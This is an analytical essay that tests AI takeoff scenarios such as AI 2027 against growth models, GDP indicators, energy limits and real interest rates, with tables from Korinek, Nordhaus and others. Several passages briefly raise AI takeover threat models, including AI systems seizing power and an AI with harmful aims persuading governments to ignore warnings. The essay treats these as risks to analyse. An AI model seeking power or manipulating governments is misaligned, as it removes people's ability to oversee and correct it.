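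The best value of *σ* is uncertain. Economists have mostly estimated how easily capital as a whole replaces labour as a whole, and the studies that Jones and Tonetti cite give results from about 0.3 to 0.7. Jones and Tonetti argue that *σ* must be lower than these estimates, because firms can also respond to a change in costs by automating more tasks. They also point out that the share of American business income going to owners of computers and related equipment rose to 4.3% around 2000 and has since fallen to 3.0%, even though computing power has grown enormously. A *σ* below one would produce this fall, because something that becomes plentiful would also become so cheap that total spending on it drops. But Korinek and colleagues, who choose 0.5, note that some estimates based on occupations are above one.

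### Three American economies in 2030

The economist Anton Korinek developed a detailed version of this check with Charles Jones and three colleagues. The AI company Anthropic's research institute published it in September 2026. Their model divides American workers into two groups, and AI directly affects only those in cognitive occupations, such as management, professional, sales and office work, which employ 62% of workers. In the model, AI affects 14% of all tasks in mid-2026, and people use it for a tenth of that work. The three scenarios make different assumptions about the start of 2030.

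| Assumption for 2030 | Modest | Substantial | Extreme |
|---|---|---|---|
| Share of all tasks that AI affects | 20% | 30% | 50% |
| How much of that work people use AI for | 20% | 40% | 60% |
| Share of all work done with AI | 4% | 12% | 30% |
| Productivity gain where people use AI | 35% | 57% | 123% |
| Share of AI use that replaces a worker | 50% | 75% | 90% |
| New human tasks for every 100 automated | 50 | 25 | 0 |

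The model turns these assumptions into the following results.

| Result in 2030 | Modest | Substantial | Extreme |
|---|---|---|---|
| GDP, compared with no AI | +1.6% | +8.3% | +32% |
| GDP growth over the previous year | 2.4% | 5.4% | 15.4% |
| TFP, compared with no AI | +0.7% | +3.1% | +13.4% |
| Capital stock, compared with no AI | +2.3% | +13.8% | +56% |
| Labour's share of income (60% without AI) | 59% | 56% | 45% |
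| Cognitive wages, compared with no AI | +0.4% | −0.3% | −11.5% |
| Other wages, compared with no AI | +1.1% | +5.9% | +34% |
| Unemployment (3.8% without AI) | 3.9% | 4.6% | 11.9% |

A reader can reproduce the TFP figures approximately by multiplying labour's share of income, the share of tasks affected, the extent of use and the logarithm of the productivity gain. For the substantial scenario this gives 0.6 × 0.30 × 0.40 × 0.45 = 0.032, or about 3%. GDP rises by more than TFP because firms also install more capital. In the extreme scenario, growth accounting attributes about 13 points of the extra output to TFP and 21 to capital, and subtracts five for lost jobs. (These are logarithmic points. They come to 29, against an actual gain of 28, because the income shares change along the way.)

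So the extreme scenario depends more on new capital than on higher productivity, and it needs an extraordinary amount. A capital stock 56% above its normal path means extra capital worth about two years of GDP, nearly all of it built between mid-2026 and the start of 2030. Spread evenly over those three and a half years, the extra investment would be about 56% of GDP a year, on top of the normal 24%. Even after allowing for the scenario's higher GDP, total investment would take up nearly three-quarters of GDP, leaving little more than a quarter for private consumption and everything else.

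Korinek and colleagues acknowledge that their capital supply is more generous than five years of saving at historical rates would allow. They argue that much of the new capital would be computing equipment, which the world market can finance and companies can build in a year or two. Foreign money would help, but somebody would still have to manufacture the equipment. When they ran the model with a less responsive capital supply, the extreme scenario's capital stock was 34% above its normal path and GDP was 21% above, but average wages were 9% below. Even this version needs extra investment of about a third of GDP a year. If the country could invest only an extra 10% of GDP a year, the gain in GDP would probably be closer to 10% than 32%.

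The model is cautious in other ways. It assumes no advances in robotics, which is the main reason it stops in 2030. Research funding is a fixed share of GDP, so research speeds up only because GDP is larger, and by 2030 the stock of ideas in the extreme scenario is only 0.6% above its normal path. The model therefore can't produce the research feedback that *AI 2027* relies on. Anyone who expects AI to improve itself has to include the effect in the assumed productivity gain. The model also leaves out financial crises and any fall in spending caused by layoffs.

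Korinek and colleagues describe the scenarios as illustrations and attach no probabilities to them. They asked 10,980 American adults what they expected of AI and ran the answers through the model. For those who answered every question, the model produced a median GDP gain of 8.6%, close to the gain in the substantial scenario.

### If all thinking became free

Korinek and colleagues name *AI 2027* as one benchmark for their extreme scenario, but their scenario is much milder. It has AI doing about half of all cognitive work at the start of 2030, whereas in *AI 2027* AI can do every cognitive task by December 2027. A better test of *AI 2027* would keep their model's starting numbers but make all cognitive work free and assume that everyone who loses a job finds physical or personal work. These assumptions are more generous than *AI 2027* itself, because companies would take time to adopt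 the technology and running it would still cost money.

How far output could rise then depends on *σ* and on the supply of capital:

| *σ* | With today's capital stock | If capital grows in step with output |
|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | 1.4 times | 4 times |
| 0.5 | 2.1 times | 7 times |
| 0.75 | 5.6 times | 50 times |

The last column uses the labour-only formula with *s* = 62%. This formula gives the limit for an economy with unlimited capital available at the usual return, even though it seems to ignore capital.

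At *σ* = 0.5, output would soon double if thinking were free, and the richer economy could then invest much more. If it invested half its output, its capital would grow by about 25% in the first year, and output would grow by about 20% from that alone. Growth would slow as output approached seven times its original level, because people would still be doing all the physical work they do today. A sevenfold rise equals about seven and a half years of growth at 30% a year.

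A short period of explosive growth after AI masters cognitive work is therefore consistent with the economics. But such growth can't continue for decades without better robots, unless *σ* is well above most estimates. An author who predicts a hundredfold rise in output has to explain who or what will build the houses, repair the machines and look after the patients.

### Why growth models disagree

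*Forecasts of AI & Economic Growth* (Cunningham, 2025), a draft survey of the literature, collects published estimates of AI's effect on growth that range from an extra 0.07 percentage points a year to growth of about 30% a year.

The low figure comes from the economist Daron Acemoglu. He assumed that AI could affect 20% of American tasks and that companies would find it profitable to automate 23% of those within ten years, or 4.6% of all tasks. Labour costs on these tasks would fall by 27%. Multiplying 4.6% by 27%, and then by labour's share of costs, gives a rise in TFP of about 0.7% over the decade. The modest scenario of Korinek and colleagues has almost the same inputs and reaches the same 0.7%, but by 2030.

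The high figure comes from Epoch AI's model *GATE* (2025). It simulates a loop in which investment pays for chips and research, these let AI do more tasks, and the extra output pays for further investment. Here too, tasks are hard to substitute for one another, but AI can eventually do all of them. Cunningham reports that with the default settings, world output grows by 30% a year by 2035, and growth can exceed 20% when AI has automated only 30% of tasks. He also quotes the lead author, Ege Erdil, as saying he does not personally expect growth that fast over the next ten years.

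*GATE* reaches such high growth partly because a single planner makes all the decisions, knows in advance what AI will be able to do, and invests for everyone's benefit. According to Cunningham, the model's best level of AI investment for 2025 was about $25 trillion, at least a fifth of world output. Companies spent far less. They may have missed an extraordinary opportunity, but they also didn't know whether AI would work and couldn't expect to keep all the benefits. Users can switch on settings that account for this uncertainty and for the benefits that investors can't keep. The model is also biased toward lower growth in one respect, because it leaves out technological progress outside AI, including any that AI brings about. It doesn't produce wages, prices or interest rates, so nobody can compare those with real ones.

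Jones and Tonetti instead start from history, estimating that if American businesses had automated no further tasks after 1950, the country would have lost at least 87% of its later TFP growth. The gains came from moving work from people, who improve slowly, to machines, which improve quickly. If AI continues this pattern, growth reaches only 2.5% a year by 2075, and income per person in 2060 is 13% above its old trend. If machines everywhere improve as fast as they have in the computer industry, growth passes 6% in 2030, approaches 10% in 2040 and becomes infinite before 2060. Growth becomes infinite only if machines can eventually do every essential task. If 3% of tasks always need a person, growth eventually falls to about 0.5% a year.

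These results depend on a measurement that Jones and Tonetti call "heroic". They asked ChatGPT to list the essential tasks in each industry and estimate when machines took them over. From these estimates, they calculate that machines' productivity grows at least 3.6 percentage points a year faster than people's. If ChatGPT's estimates imply twice the true rate of automation, that minimum falls to 0.1 points.

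Critics have also objected to the model's structure. *Why Economists and AI optimists talk past each other* (2026) points out that new ideas in the model improve all tasks in a fixed pattern, although companies would have strong reasons to work on the bottlenecks first. The model also has no separate stock of digital workers that could grow faster than the human population, and no way for AI to improve AI in particular. *weak links and limits to economic growth* (2026) disagrees about the inputs rather than about how bottlenecks work. It gives 13% growth by 2040 as the fastest case but predicts at least 30% by then, because its author thinks automation will come sooner.

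In *Quantifying AI's Economic Potential*, a report for the research organisation RAND, Sytsma (2025) compares two extremes. In Tool World, AI only helps people work. In Agent World, AI systems can replace workers and researchers and make copies of themselves. Over many simulations from 2025 to 2045, Agent World's economy grows faster by an average of 3.8 percentage points a year (median 2.6) and ends up three to four times larger on average. A steady gap of 3.8 points would make it only about twice as large after 20 years. The average final size is higher because Agent World becomes at least thousands of times larger in a few simulations. In about 2% of all simulations, Tool World grows faster because Agent World has inefficient AI workers and too little computing power.

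| Model | Result | Assumption that matters most |
|---|---|---|
| Acemoglu | 0.07 points of extra TFP growth a year | AI changes less than 5% of tasks in ten years |
| Jones and Tonetti, historical pattern | 2.5% growth by 2075 | Machines improve as they have across American business |
| Sytsma, Agent World | 4–6% average growth to 2045 | AI can replace workers and researchers |
| Jones and Tonetti, computer industry | Nearly 10% growth by 2040 | All machines improve as fast as computers have |
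| Korinek and colleagues, extreme | 15% growth by 2030 | AI does 30% of all work, and capital is plentiful |
| *GATE* | 30% growth by 2035 | AI can eventually do every task, and investors see this coming |

Jones and Tonetti also cite a 2023 review by Erdil and Tamay Besiroglu, who both worked on *GATE*, as one of the studies that raise the possibility of explosive growth once AI automates both production and research. Charles Jones worked on two of the models in the table, whose results for 2030 range from almost no change to 15% growth. Economists' assumptions therefore explain the disagreement better than their general attitudes to AI do.

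### When a story fails the check

Much of this disagreement doesn't matter for checking a scenario. Acemoglu's estimate is low mainly because he expects AI to do little, but a scenario such as *AI 2027* already specifies what AI can do. Differences in inputs alone can have a large effect. The three scenarios of Korinek and colleagues use the same equations and the same *σ*, but their GDP gains differ twentyfold.

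But models can also give different results from identical inputs. When all cognitive work was free, the limit on output ranged from 1.4 to 50 times its original level, depending only on *σ* and the supply of capital. So if output rises tenfold in a scenario but the model allows only a doubling, the error may be in the model.

A more useful approach is to calculate what *σ* the story needs. If AI makes a share *s* of work free and output rises *M*-fold, then, even with plentiful capital and free movement of workers,

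*σ* must be at least 1 − ln(1/(1 − *s*)) / ln *M*

A story in which AI does 30% of all work and output quadruples requires a *σ* of at least 1 − 0.357/1.386 = 0.74. That is higher than the values used by Korinek and colleagues or by Jones and Tonetti, but not higher than every estimate. The story's author can defend a high *σ*, give AI more of the work, or name something the model leaves out, such as new products or research aimed at the bottlenecks. If none of these is convincing, the story has a problem. A critic should also state which value of *σ* the objection depends on.

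Passing the check is also weak evidence, because an author can choose inputs that produce the desired output. The extreme scenario is consistent with 15% growth because its creators assumed that AI would do 30% of all work by 2030, and the model contains no evidence for that assumption.

The rest of a scenario can hold even if its forecast of economic output is implausible. The AI systems in *AI 2027* need the ability to take over, which doesn't require a large GDP. Jones argues that bottlenecks may delay the benefits of AI but bring some of its dangers forward, because damaging one essential part of the economy can stop all of it. His example is someone using an AI that excels at programming to hack the financial system.

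### Limits that hold in every model

Some checks don't depend on what an economist assumes about substitution (*σ*). Any scenario needs enough electricity, chips, equipment and buyers. The extreme scenario, for example, needs enough investment to fund its new capital, whichever model is used.

Electricity is easier to check. Running all year, the 38 gigawatts of AI data centres in *AI 2027*'s version of 2026 would use about 333 terawatt-hours, or 1% of the world's electricity demand in 2025. If a sequel had this rise tenfold in three years, the electricity supply for AI alone would have to grow by an average of about 1,000 terawatt-hours a year, more than one and a half times the record increase in solar generation in 2025. More efficient chips could reduce the need, or a boom in gas-fired power could help meet it, but the story would have to include one of these early enough for the equipment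 to be ready.

The extreme scenario of Korinek and colleagues is fairly plausible in the number of chips it requires. The share of all work done with AI rises from 1.4% to 30% in three and a half years, or about 2.4-fold a year. If the computing power needed to run AI on a given task falls as quickly as the estimates for training quoted earlier, by a factor of 1.5 to 3 a year, the stock of chips would have to grow by at most about 60% a year. It would have to grow faster if harder tasks each need much more computing power.

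Speed also adds to the cost. *GATE* represents this by charging extra for rapid expansion. Adding an amount *I* to a capital stock *K* costs

*I* + *aI*² / (2*K*)

where *a* is roughly the number of years in which the economy could double its capital without serious strain. If *a* is two years, expanding the stock by 10% in a year costs 10% more than the equipment itself, but doubling it in a year costs twice as much as the equipment. A story that gives the right total investment can still fail if it squeezes ten years of construction into one.

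Finally, somebody has to buy the output. In the extreme scenario, total wages are almost the same as they would be without AI, while income from capital is 81% higher, so the extra spending has to come from owners of capital. That is possible if they are paying for an enormous building programme. But a scenario in which wages collapse, investment stays at normal levels and shops sell several times as much as before needs an explanation of who the customers are. It also needs to account for the period before the new income arrives, when laid-off workers spend less and companies may cancel the investment that the rest of the scenario depends on.

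## What GDP can and cannot reveal

In the extreme scenario of Korinek and colleagues, the American economy grows by 15% in a single year, which GDP figures would clearly show. But GDP may not provide an early sign that such growth is some years away. It measures what a country produces, mostly at the prices buyers pay, and AI could change a great deal before it changes that total.

### A slow doubling before a fast one

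Paul Christiano proposed a widely used test in February 2018, when he wrote that he expected world output to complete a doubling over four years before it first doubled within one year. Those doublings require annual growth of about 19% and 100%, respectively. People who study AI call this sequence a slow takeoff, although 19% would be roughly six times the present growth rate.

He reasoned that before anyone builds an extremely capable AI, somebody will probably build a slightly worse one that is almost as useful. History offers some support for this view. According to AI Impacts, every doubling of world output followed an earlier doubling over a period four times as long, except between 4,000 and 3,000 BC and, most likely, between 10,000 and 4,000 BC. The output figures for those two periods are little better than guesses.

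Yudkowsky and Christiano (2021) debated the idea in writing. Eliezer Yudkowsky, who has long warned that advanced AI could kill everyone, expected economic growth to stay around 5% a year until that happened. He thought regulation and habit would keep weaker systems from changing output much. For example, an AI that designs a vaccine in an hour instead of a day saves little time if approval takes months. He also argued that a small technical improvement can have an abrupt effect. If each generation of neutrons in a nuclear reactor is 0.999 times as large as the last, the reaction has almost died out after 10,000 generations, but if the factor is 1.001, it has grown about 22,000-fold.

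The reactor example shows that smooth progress can produce a sudden result, but it doesn't show that AI has such a threshold. Weak AI systems have since earned a lot of money, which fits Christiano's view better, though Yudkowsky had allowed for that. Yudkowsky's forecast also can't be tested with GDP, because until the end it predicts the same ordinary growth as a forecast in which AI never matters much.

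A scenario can fail Christiano's test even if AI improves smoothly. *A "slow takeoff" might still look fast* points out that AI could grow quickly for years while remaining a tiny part of the economy, and then overtake everything else. Christiano replied with a simple model in which world output is human output plus AI output. Suppose human output grows by 3% a year and AI output triples every year. The first one-year doubling of world output begins when AI produces about as much as people do. World output has already grown 2.2-fold in the previous four years, so the scenario passes the test. If AI output instead grows fivefold every year, the first one-year doubling begins when AI produces only a third as much as people do. World output has then grown by only 50% in the previous four years, so the scenario fails.

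Christiano thought AI output was already growing more than threefold a year, but he expected it to slow because investment can't keep multiplying and AI researchers need computers that take time to build. On the other hand, companies might use most of their AI for AI research, which could speed up progress while adding little to the rest of the economy. He had originally given a 30% chance that output would fail his test, meaning that the warning he described wouldn't come in that form. He raised this to 40–50%, mostly for cases close to the boundary.

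### Kokotajlo's case against GDP

Kokotajlo objected to using economic growth to time AI progress in his 2020 essay *Against GDP as a metric for timelines and takeoff speeds*. He cared most about what he called the point of no return, when people lose most of their ability to reduce the risks from AI. Advances in AI would cause both this loss and faster growth. But the two might depend on different AI abilities and take different amounts of time to follow, so he saw no particular reason to expect the growth first.

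Before AI can raise world growth, companies have to design products, test them, build factories and displace established competitors, which could take years. Seizing political or military power can be quicker; Cortés conquered Mexico in two years. An AI that costs a million dollars a day to run is too expensive to replace office workers, but a political faction might find it worth the price as a strategist. Rival superpowers might hoard their best systems instead of selling them. An AI with harmful aims might need only to persuade governments to keep ignoring the few people who warn about it.

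Kokotajlo reported hearing that anyone who saw a 50% chance of transformative AI by 2032 should see a nearly 50% chance of world GDP growth reaching 8% a year by 2025. Growth in 2025 was far below 8%. Anyone who accepted this reasoning would now have to drop the 2032 date, unlike someone who accepted Kokotajlo's argument.

His historical precedent was European conquest. By 1700, Europeans ruled most of the Americas, the Philippines and the East Indies, yet world output didn't clearly take off until around 1850. Christiano replied that growth was already unusual by 1700. Britain's population had grown 0.14% a year from 1000 to 1500 and 0.39% a year from 1500 to 1700. Even the lower rate was fast by ancient standards. Over 6,000 years, it would have multiplied a population about 4,000-fold, whereas standard estimates for the world over such a period are closer to 50-fold.

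Kokotajlo agreed that output in the most advanced country would be a better guide than world output, but thought most of his points still held. Christiano then described a modern version of the same history, in which American output doubles in 15 years and then again in seven. A cautious observer might not accept that growth had changed until the end of the seven-year doubling, and strange things would have been happening for years by then. Christiano didn't find that scenario surprising. Kokotajlo called it plausible and conceded that the European precedent supported his argument less than he had thought, though he still believed the point of no return could come well before faster growth.

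Kokotajlo called his arguments inconclusive and allowed that rapid growth might come years before the point of no return. They are still enough to show that ordinary GDP growth is poor evidence of safety. But they can't be used to defend a scenario with rapid growth by a certain date if that growth doesn't arrive, because GDP is the right measure for that prediction.

### Slow adoption and the J-curve

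A technology can become famous long before enough people use it heavily enough to change national output. The Economist's *AI productivity boom stalls despite GDP growth and rising generative AI adoption*, from March 2026, cites estimates that Americans used generative AI in 5.7% of their working hours in mid-2025, up from 4.1% in late 2024. About 13% of working-age adults used it every day. If AI made those hours 25% more productive, labour productivity across the economy would be only about 1.4% higher, a gain built up over several years.

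Adopting AI can make productivity look worse at first, a pattern that the Stanford economist Erik Brynjolfsson and his colleagues call the productivity J-curve. Suppose a company has 100 workers who each produce one unit, and it assigns five of them to redesign its work around AI. Measured output falls to 95, because statisticians mostly treat the redesign as a cost even though it creates something valuable. Two years later the five are back at their old jobs, and the 100 workers produce 110 units. Measured productivity has risen by 16% from its low point, but the real improvement since the start is 10%. The statistics therefore understate productivity growth during the investment and overstate it during the later period, which Brynjolfsson calls the harvest.

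In February 2026 he argued that the harvest had begun, citing a doubling of American productivity growth in 2025 (Ma, 2026, *One of Stanford's original AI gurus says productivity liftoff has begun*). *Tracking the economic singularity* (2026), published by the Stanford Digital Economy Lab, which he directs, reported in July that labour productivity growth showed no break from recent levels. Both statements can be true, because productivity growth varies so much that it can double without leaving its normal range.

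The J-curve is convenient for optimists because it lets them read weak productivity as a sign of a coming boom, but productivity is also weak when companies have wasted their money on AI. To tell these cases apart, an analyst needs evidence that companies are reorganising and a date by which the gains should appear.

### What the accounts miss

Some benefits never enter GDP because nobody pays for them. *Kurzweilomics Revisited* (2026), from the American think tank FAI, discusses the futurist Ray Kurzweil's attempt to estimate the value of such benefits. Kurzweil valued the time Americans spent on Facebook in 2020 at the minimum wage. About 186 million adults spending 35 minutes a day comes to 39.5 billion hours a year, worth $287 billion. The method is crude because an hour on Facebook isn't necessarily worth an hour's pay. Even if the whole $287 billion were missing from GDP, the gap would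 be less than 2% of GDP. To hide a rise in growth from 2% to 30%, unpriced benefits would have to increase by more than a quarter of GDP every year.

AI is also hard to find within the national accounts. *Is Software Eating the World?* (Bontadini, Corrado and colleagues, 2026) explains that AI has no category of its own and is spread across software, computers and data. The accounts treat a server as an investment when a company buys it, but treat the same computing power as an everyday expense when the company rents it from a cloud provider, so they understate how much AI capital ordinary companies use. Price indexes can hide progress too. Suppose spending on AI services doubles while the price of a given amount of work falls by 90%. Real use has risen 20-fold, but if the index records a price fall of only 50%, real use appears to have risen fourfold.

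Looking at separate industries helps somewhat. Bontadini and colleagues cite their own forthcoming finding that software producers, which make up only about 6% of the US nonfarm business economy, contributed more than 40% of the recent acceleration in TFP growth. The acceleration began in 2017, before chatbots, so AI can't be the whole cause.

Quarterly GDP growth is also noisy. FAI fitted a standard statistical model to American quarterly growth since late 2020. A single quarter at an annual rate of 10% would fall well outside the model's 99% range, but a quarter at 5% would not. Revisions to the first estimates often move a quarter's annualised growth by about a percentage point. If quarterly growth typically varies by two points around its average, and AI adds one point, the difference takes about 16 quarters to reach two standard errors, much longer than the nine-month takeoff in *AI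 2027*.

The scenario's most important changes also happen inside one company. In *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis*, a RAND report that language models largely drafted, Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues (2026) distinguish between what AI can do, how widely people deploy it and how much society changes. They consider AI's contribution to AI research the most relevant early sign of a rapid gain in ability, but think outsiders would struggle to infer it from indirect evidence. GDP is especially unhelpful here because nobody sells the research that a company does for its own use, so statisticians value it at what it cost. If automated researchers made fifty times as many discoveries with the same staff and chips, that part of GDP would stay the same.

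### One company's revenue

Anthropic's revenue grew twelvefold in a year, from $1.4 billion in the third quarter of 2025 to $17 billion in the third quarter of 2026, according to a securities filing that Fortune covered in *Anthropic's growth slowed and costs jumped in the third quarter*. Probably few companies of this size have ever grown as fast. At an annual rate, the latest revenue is $68 billion, or about 0.2% of American GDP, which is a little over $30 trillion.

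Revenue also differs from value added, which GDP measures. A company's value added is its sales minus what it buys from other companies, and Anthropic buys a lot of computing. When a law firm subscribes to Claude, Anthropic's AI system, the payment adds to Anthropic's value added but reduces the law firm's. GDP rises only if the firm produces more or frees up people who produce something elsewhere. If AI saves customers far more than they pay for it, the eventual effect on GDP could be several times Anthropic's revenue.

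The next table extrapolates revenue in two ways and holds GDP constant. Neither column is a forecast. The first uses the latest quarter's growth rate, which was already much lower than the previous quarter's.

| Years from now | Share of GDP if revenue grows 47% a quarter | Share of GDP if revenue grows 50% a year |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.2% | 0.2% |
| 1 | 1% | 0.3% |
| 2 | 5% | 0.5% |
| 3 | 22% | 0.7% |

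After one year the columns differ by less than 1% of GDP, a gap that data revisions or the effects of interest rates and oil prices could easily hide. Two years later the economies they describe are very different. Someone watching the company's accounts could tell within a few quarters which path the company was on.

Christiano thought the biggest question for his doubling test was how much AI would earn before it became transformative. He thought a slow takeoff very likely if revenue reached tens of trillions of dollars, but if it reached only tens or hundreds of billions, whether takeoff was slow would depend heavily on how people valued speculative investments in AI. Anthropic's revenue is still in the lower of these ranges.

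### Nordhaus's tests

Economists can look for changes that should come before a jump in GDP. William Nordhaus proposed such tests in *Are We Approaching an Economic Singularity?* (2021). He defined a singularity as a boundary that improvements in computing and AI would cross, after which economic growth would keep rising. He looked separately at what people buy and how companies produce it.

On the demand side, consumers buy goods that improve quickly, such as computing, and goods that hardly improve, such as handicrafts. As computing gets cheaper, growth in total consumption depends on how readily people substitute one for the other. If the price of computing halves and the elasticity of substitution is 0.5, they buy about 41% more computing but spend less on it, so the goods that hardly improve come to dominate their budgets and growth falls. If the elasticity is 2, they buy four times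 as much computing and spend twice as much on it, and growth rises towards that of the faster sector, though demand alone cannot push it any higher.

In the 2017 version of the paper, Nordhaus checked this against 89 categories of American consumption going back to 1929. Goods whose prices fell fastest tended to lose a little of their share of spending. This shift slowed consumption growth by about 0.1% a year, so the demand side showed no sign of acceleration.

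The supply side can produce a real explosion. Suppose companies can easily replace workers with information capital, meaning computers and software, so that the elasticity of substitution between them is above one. As this capital improves, it accounts for more and more of production until labour hardly matters. Output growth is then

*h* + *s* × (*Y* / *K*)

where *h* is the rate at which the capital improves, *s* is the share of output that people invest, *Y* is output and *K* is the capital stock. Because each unit of capital keeps getting more productive, *Y*/*K* also grows at the rate *h*, and growth therefore never stops rising. With *h* at 10%, *s* at 20% and *Y*/*K* starting at 0.4, output grows by 18% a year at first, 32% after ten years and 69% after twenty. An economy that starts with plenty of human labour takes much longer to get there. In Nordhaus's simulation, with an elasticity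 of 1.25, growth goes off the chart after about 70 years. Wages also rise very fast, even though workers receive a shrinking share of income.

He derived six tests from the supply side and applied them to American data up to about 2015.

| Sign of an approaching singularity | What Nordhaus found | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Capital easily replaces labour | Elasticity close to one | Ambiguous |
| Productivity growth rises | It peaked in the 1950s | Negative |
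| Capital's share of income rises | Up almost half a percentage point a year since 2000 | Positive |
| Capital grows ever faster relative to output | The ratio had fallen slowly since 1960 | Negative |
| Information capital makes up more of all capital | Its share was rising, mostly because of software and other intellectual property | Positive |
| Hidden progress raises productivity outside the computing industries | No broad acceleration | Negative |

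Nordhaus defined the singularity as the point where growth passes 20% a year, and both positive tests suggested it was about a century or more away. In his simulation, growth reaches that rate when capital receives about 80% of income. Capital's share was roughly 40% and rising by 0.47 percentage points a year, so it would take another 85 years to reach 80%.

This method is a sensible way to show how far the economy had to go, but it is poorly suited to predicting when an explosion would start. Under the theory, growth should accelerate, so extending a slow early trend in a straight line will tend to give a date that is too late. The data also end years before companies had today's AI. Two positive results out of six are therefore better evidence against an explosion being under way in 2015 than against one beginning in the 2030s.

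The Stanford Digital Economy Lab has updated Nordhaus's tests. It kept the three on productivity growth, capital's share and information capital. It dropped the elasticity and hidden progress because they are hard to measure regularly. It also dropped the ratio of capital to output, which might rise early in a transformation but should eventually fall as each machine produces more. It added indicators such as interest rates and electricity generation.

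For each of 12 indicators, the researchers fit a trend to data up to 2019 and simulate later values as if the series had stayed around its 2010 level. An observed value above 95% of the simulations counts as strong evidence of transformation, and one between 80% and 95% as mild evidence. On 1 July 2026, two indicators showed strong evidence, four showed mild evidence and six were neutral. The lab saw "no decisive evidence of transformation".

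If nothing had changed and the six indicators were independent, half or more would score mild or strong only about 2% of the time. They aren't independent, though, because three of them concern computers and software. The two strong results are for capital's share of income and for software and research as a share of fixed assets. Both series were rising long before 2019, so neither is a trend break by the usual definition. They score highly because the simulations don't continue that rise. Growth in output, TFP and labour productivity, where an explosion would have to appear, scored neutral.

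### Why weak effects fit both futures

Most of AI's visible effect on GDP so far comes from people preparing for it. In *The AI Boom's Two Engines*, published in November 2026, the economist Jason Furman estimated that building data centres had raised American GDP by about 0.3%. The construction boom is enormous, but most of the money goes on imports, which are subtracted when GDP is calculated. If a company imports a chip for $30,000, investment and imports both rise by $30,000, so GDP doesn't change. Adding the effect of the stock market boom, which makes shareholders richer and more willing to spend, brings the total to about 0.6%, or less than four months of normal growth.

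Neither effect requires AI to do any useful work. A boom in building useless canals would also raise GDP during construction. Furman called the evidence for productivity gains from AI "debatable and not large".

This is what a modest future would look like in 2026, but a much more extreme one could look almost the same. If the share of work done with AI grows at a steady rate in the extreme scenario of Korinek and colleagues, it is about 5% at the start of 2028. Their modest scenario reaches a similar share, 4%, in 2030, when its GDP is 1.6% above its normal path. So the extreme economy could still look like the modest one two years before its explosive growth.

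Charts of possible futures can hide a slow start to explosive growth. *The economic alignment problem of artificial intelligence* (O'Neill, Vrizzi and colleagues, 2026) plots five paths for world GDP per person from 2025 to 2050, ranging from modest growth to an intelligence explosion and human extinction. It applies each study's average growth rate from the beginning, so the explosive path separates from the others in the first year. A reader who saw ordinary growth in 2026 could wrongly conclude that the explosive path had been ruled out. If growth starts slowly and then accelerates, the average rate is a poor guide to the first few years.

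Ordinary GDP growth is stronger evidence against an extreme scenario if the scenario made such growth unlikely. Suppose a reader gives a 20% chance to a scenario in which growth explodes around 2030, and 80% to a modest future. Suppose also that ordinary growth in 2026 had a 90% chance under the modest future and an 80% chance under the extreme scenario. Seeing it should lower the extreme scenario's probability from 20% to 18%. If growth is still ordinary in 2029, and that had only a 10% chance under the extreme scenario, the scenario's probability should fall to about 3%.

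The calculation only works if the scenario includes a date by which GDP should depart from its trend. If growth is supposed to stay ordinary until the end, as Yudkowsky expected, on-trend GDP is equally likely every year whether the scenario is right or wrong, and the reader's estimate stays at 20% however long the trend continues.

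## Comparing a scenario with market prices and expert forecasts

Bond and share prices depend on what investors expect. If investors thought a scenario like *AI 2027* was likely, they would save and invest differently now, and prices would move years before GDP did. An analyst can work out which prices the scenario implies and compare them with actual ones. The analyst can also ask experts, which takes less theory, though experts usually lose nothing by being wrong.

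### Why the prospect of AI should raise interest rates

In January 2023 the economists Trevor Chow, Basil Halperin and J. Zachary Mazlish argued that the prospect of transformative AI should push up real interest rates, meaning interest rates after subtracting inflation. People who expect to be much richer in ten years have little reason to save for that time, and people who expect to be dead have even less. Either way, fewer people want to lend, so borrowers have to offer more interest. The simplest version of the argument is

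*r* = *δ* + *γg*

Here *r* is the real interest rate, *g* is the growth rate of consumption, and *δ* is how heavily people discount the future, including for the chance that they won't live to see it. The number *γ* measures how quickly extra money loses value as people get richer. If *γ* is 1, someone who becomes twice as rich values another dollar half as much.

If *δ* is 1% and *γ* is 1, growth that is certain to be 15% a year implies a real interest rate of about 16%. The US government sells bonds whose payments rise with inflation, so their published yields are real interest rates. *What Investment Data Implies about the AI Transition* (Wachter and Wachter, 2026) puts the yield on the 30-year bond at 2.7%, which corresponds to growth of 1.7% in the formula.

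The risk of extinction raises interest rates by raising *δ*. Suppose humanity has a 50% chance of dying out next year. Someone who lends $10 now must receive $20 if everyone survives to get back $10 on average, so the interest rate has to be 100%.

Chow and colleagues compared the yields of inflation-linked bonds in America, Britain, Australia and Canada with economic growth over the following 10 to 20 years. Higher yields tended to come before faster growth. But the American data begin only in 1999, so they cover barely one complete 20-year period. The academic version, *Transformative AI, existential risk, and asset pricing* (2023), added surveys of long-run expectations from 89 countries and again found higher real rates where people expected faster growth. All this evidence comes from ordinary growth rates, so applying it to 15% growth is an extrapolation.

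The evidence on how the risk of death affects saving comes from studies of individuals. When a new AIDS treatment raised life expectancy in Malawi, people saved more and spent more on education. People who learn early that they carry the gene for Huntington's disease, which shortens life, are 30 percentage points less likely to finish college. These studies support the link between life expectancy and saving, but nobody has comparable data on the risk of extinction.

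### What a low interest rate rules out

Few people are certain that AI will transform the economy, so Chow and colleagues also calculated how different probabilities of transformative AI would affect the 30-year real interest rate. They assumed that transformative AI would have a 15% chance of causing extinction and would otherwise produce economic growth of 30% a year.

| Chance of transformative AI | Rise in the 30-year real rate |
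|---|---|
| 10% by 2043 | 0.5 points |
| 20% by 2043 | 1.1 points |
| 45% by 2043 | About 3 points |
| 50% by 2032 | 6.5 points |
| 50% by 2027 | 13 points |

The actual rate at the end of 2022 was 1.6%. They concluded that market prices were clearly inconsistent with transformative AI arriving within ten years.

The last two rows are less damaging to short timelines than they look, because they assume that AI remains just as likely to arrive in each later year. A 50% chance within five years, repeated for 30 years, makes arrival 98% likely before the bond matures. Someone who thinks AI will either transform the world by 2027 or never do so should expect a much smaller effect. At worst, a chance *p* that money will be worthless when a bond matures removes a share *p* of the bond's value. Over *T* years, this raises the interest rate by at most

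−ln(1 − *p*) / *T*

| Chance that money becomes worthless | Largest rise in the 10-year rate | Largest rise in the 30-year rate |
|---|---|---|
| 5% | 0.5 points | 0.2 points |
| 10% | 1.1 points | 0.4 points |
| 50% | 6.9 points | 2.3 points |

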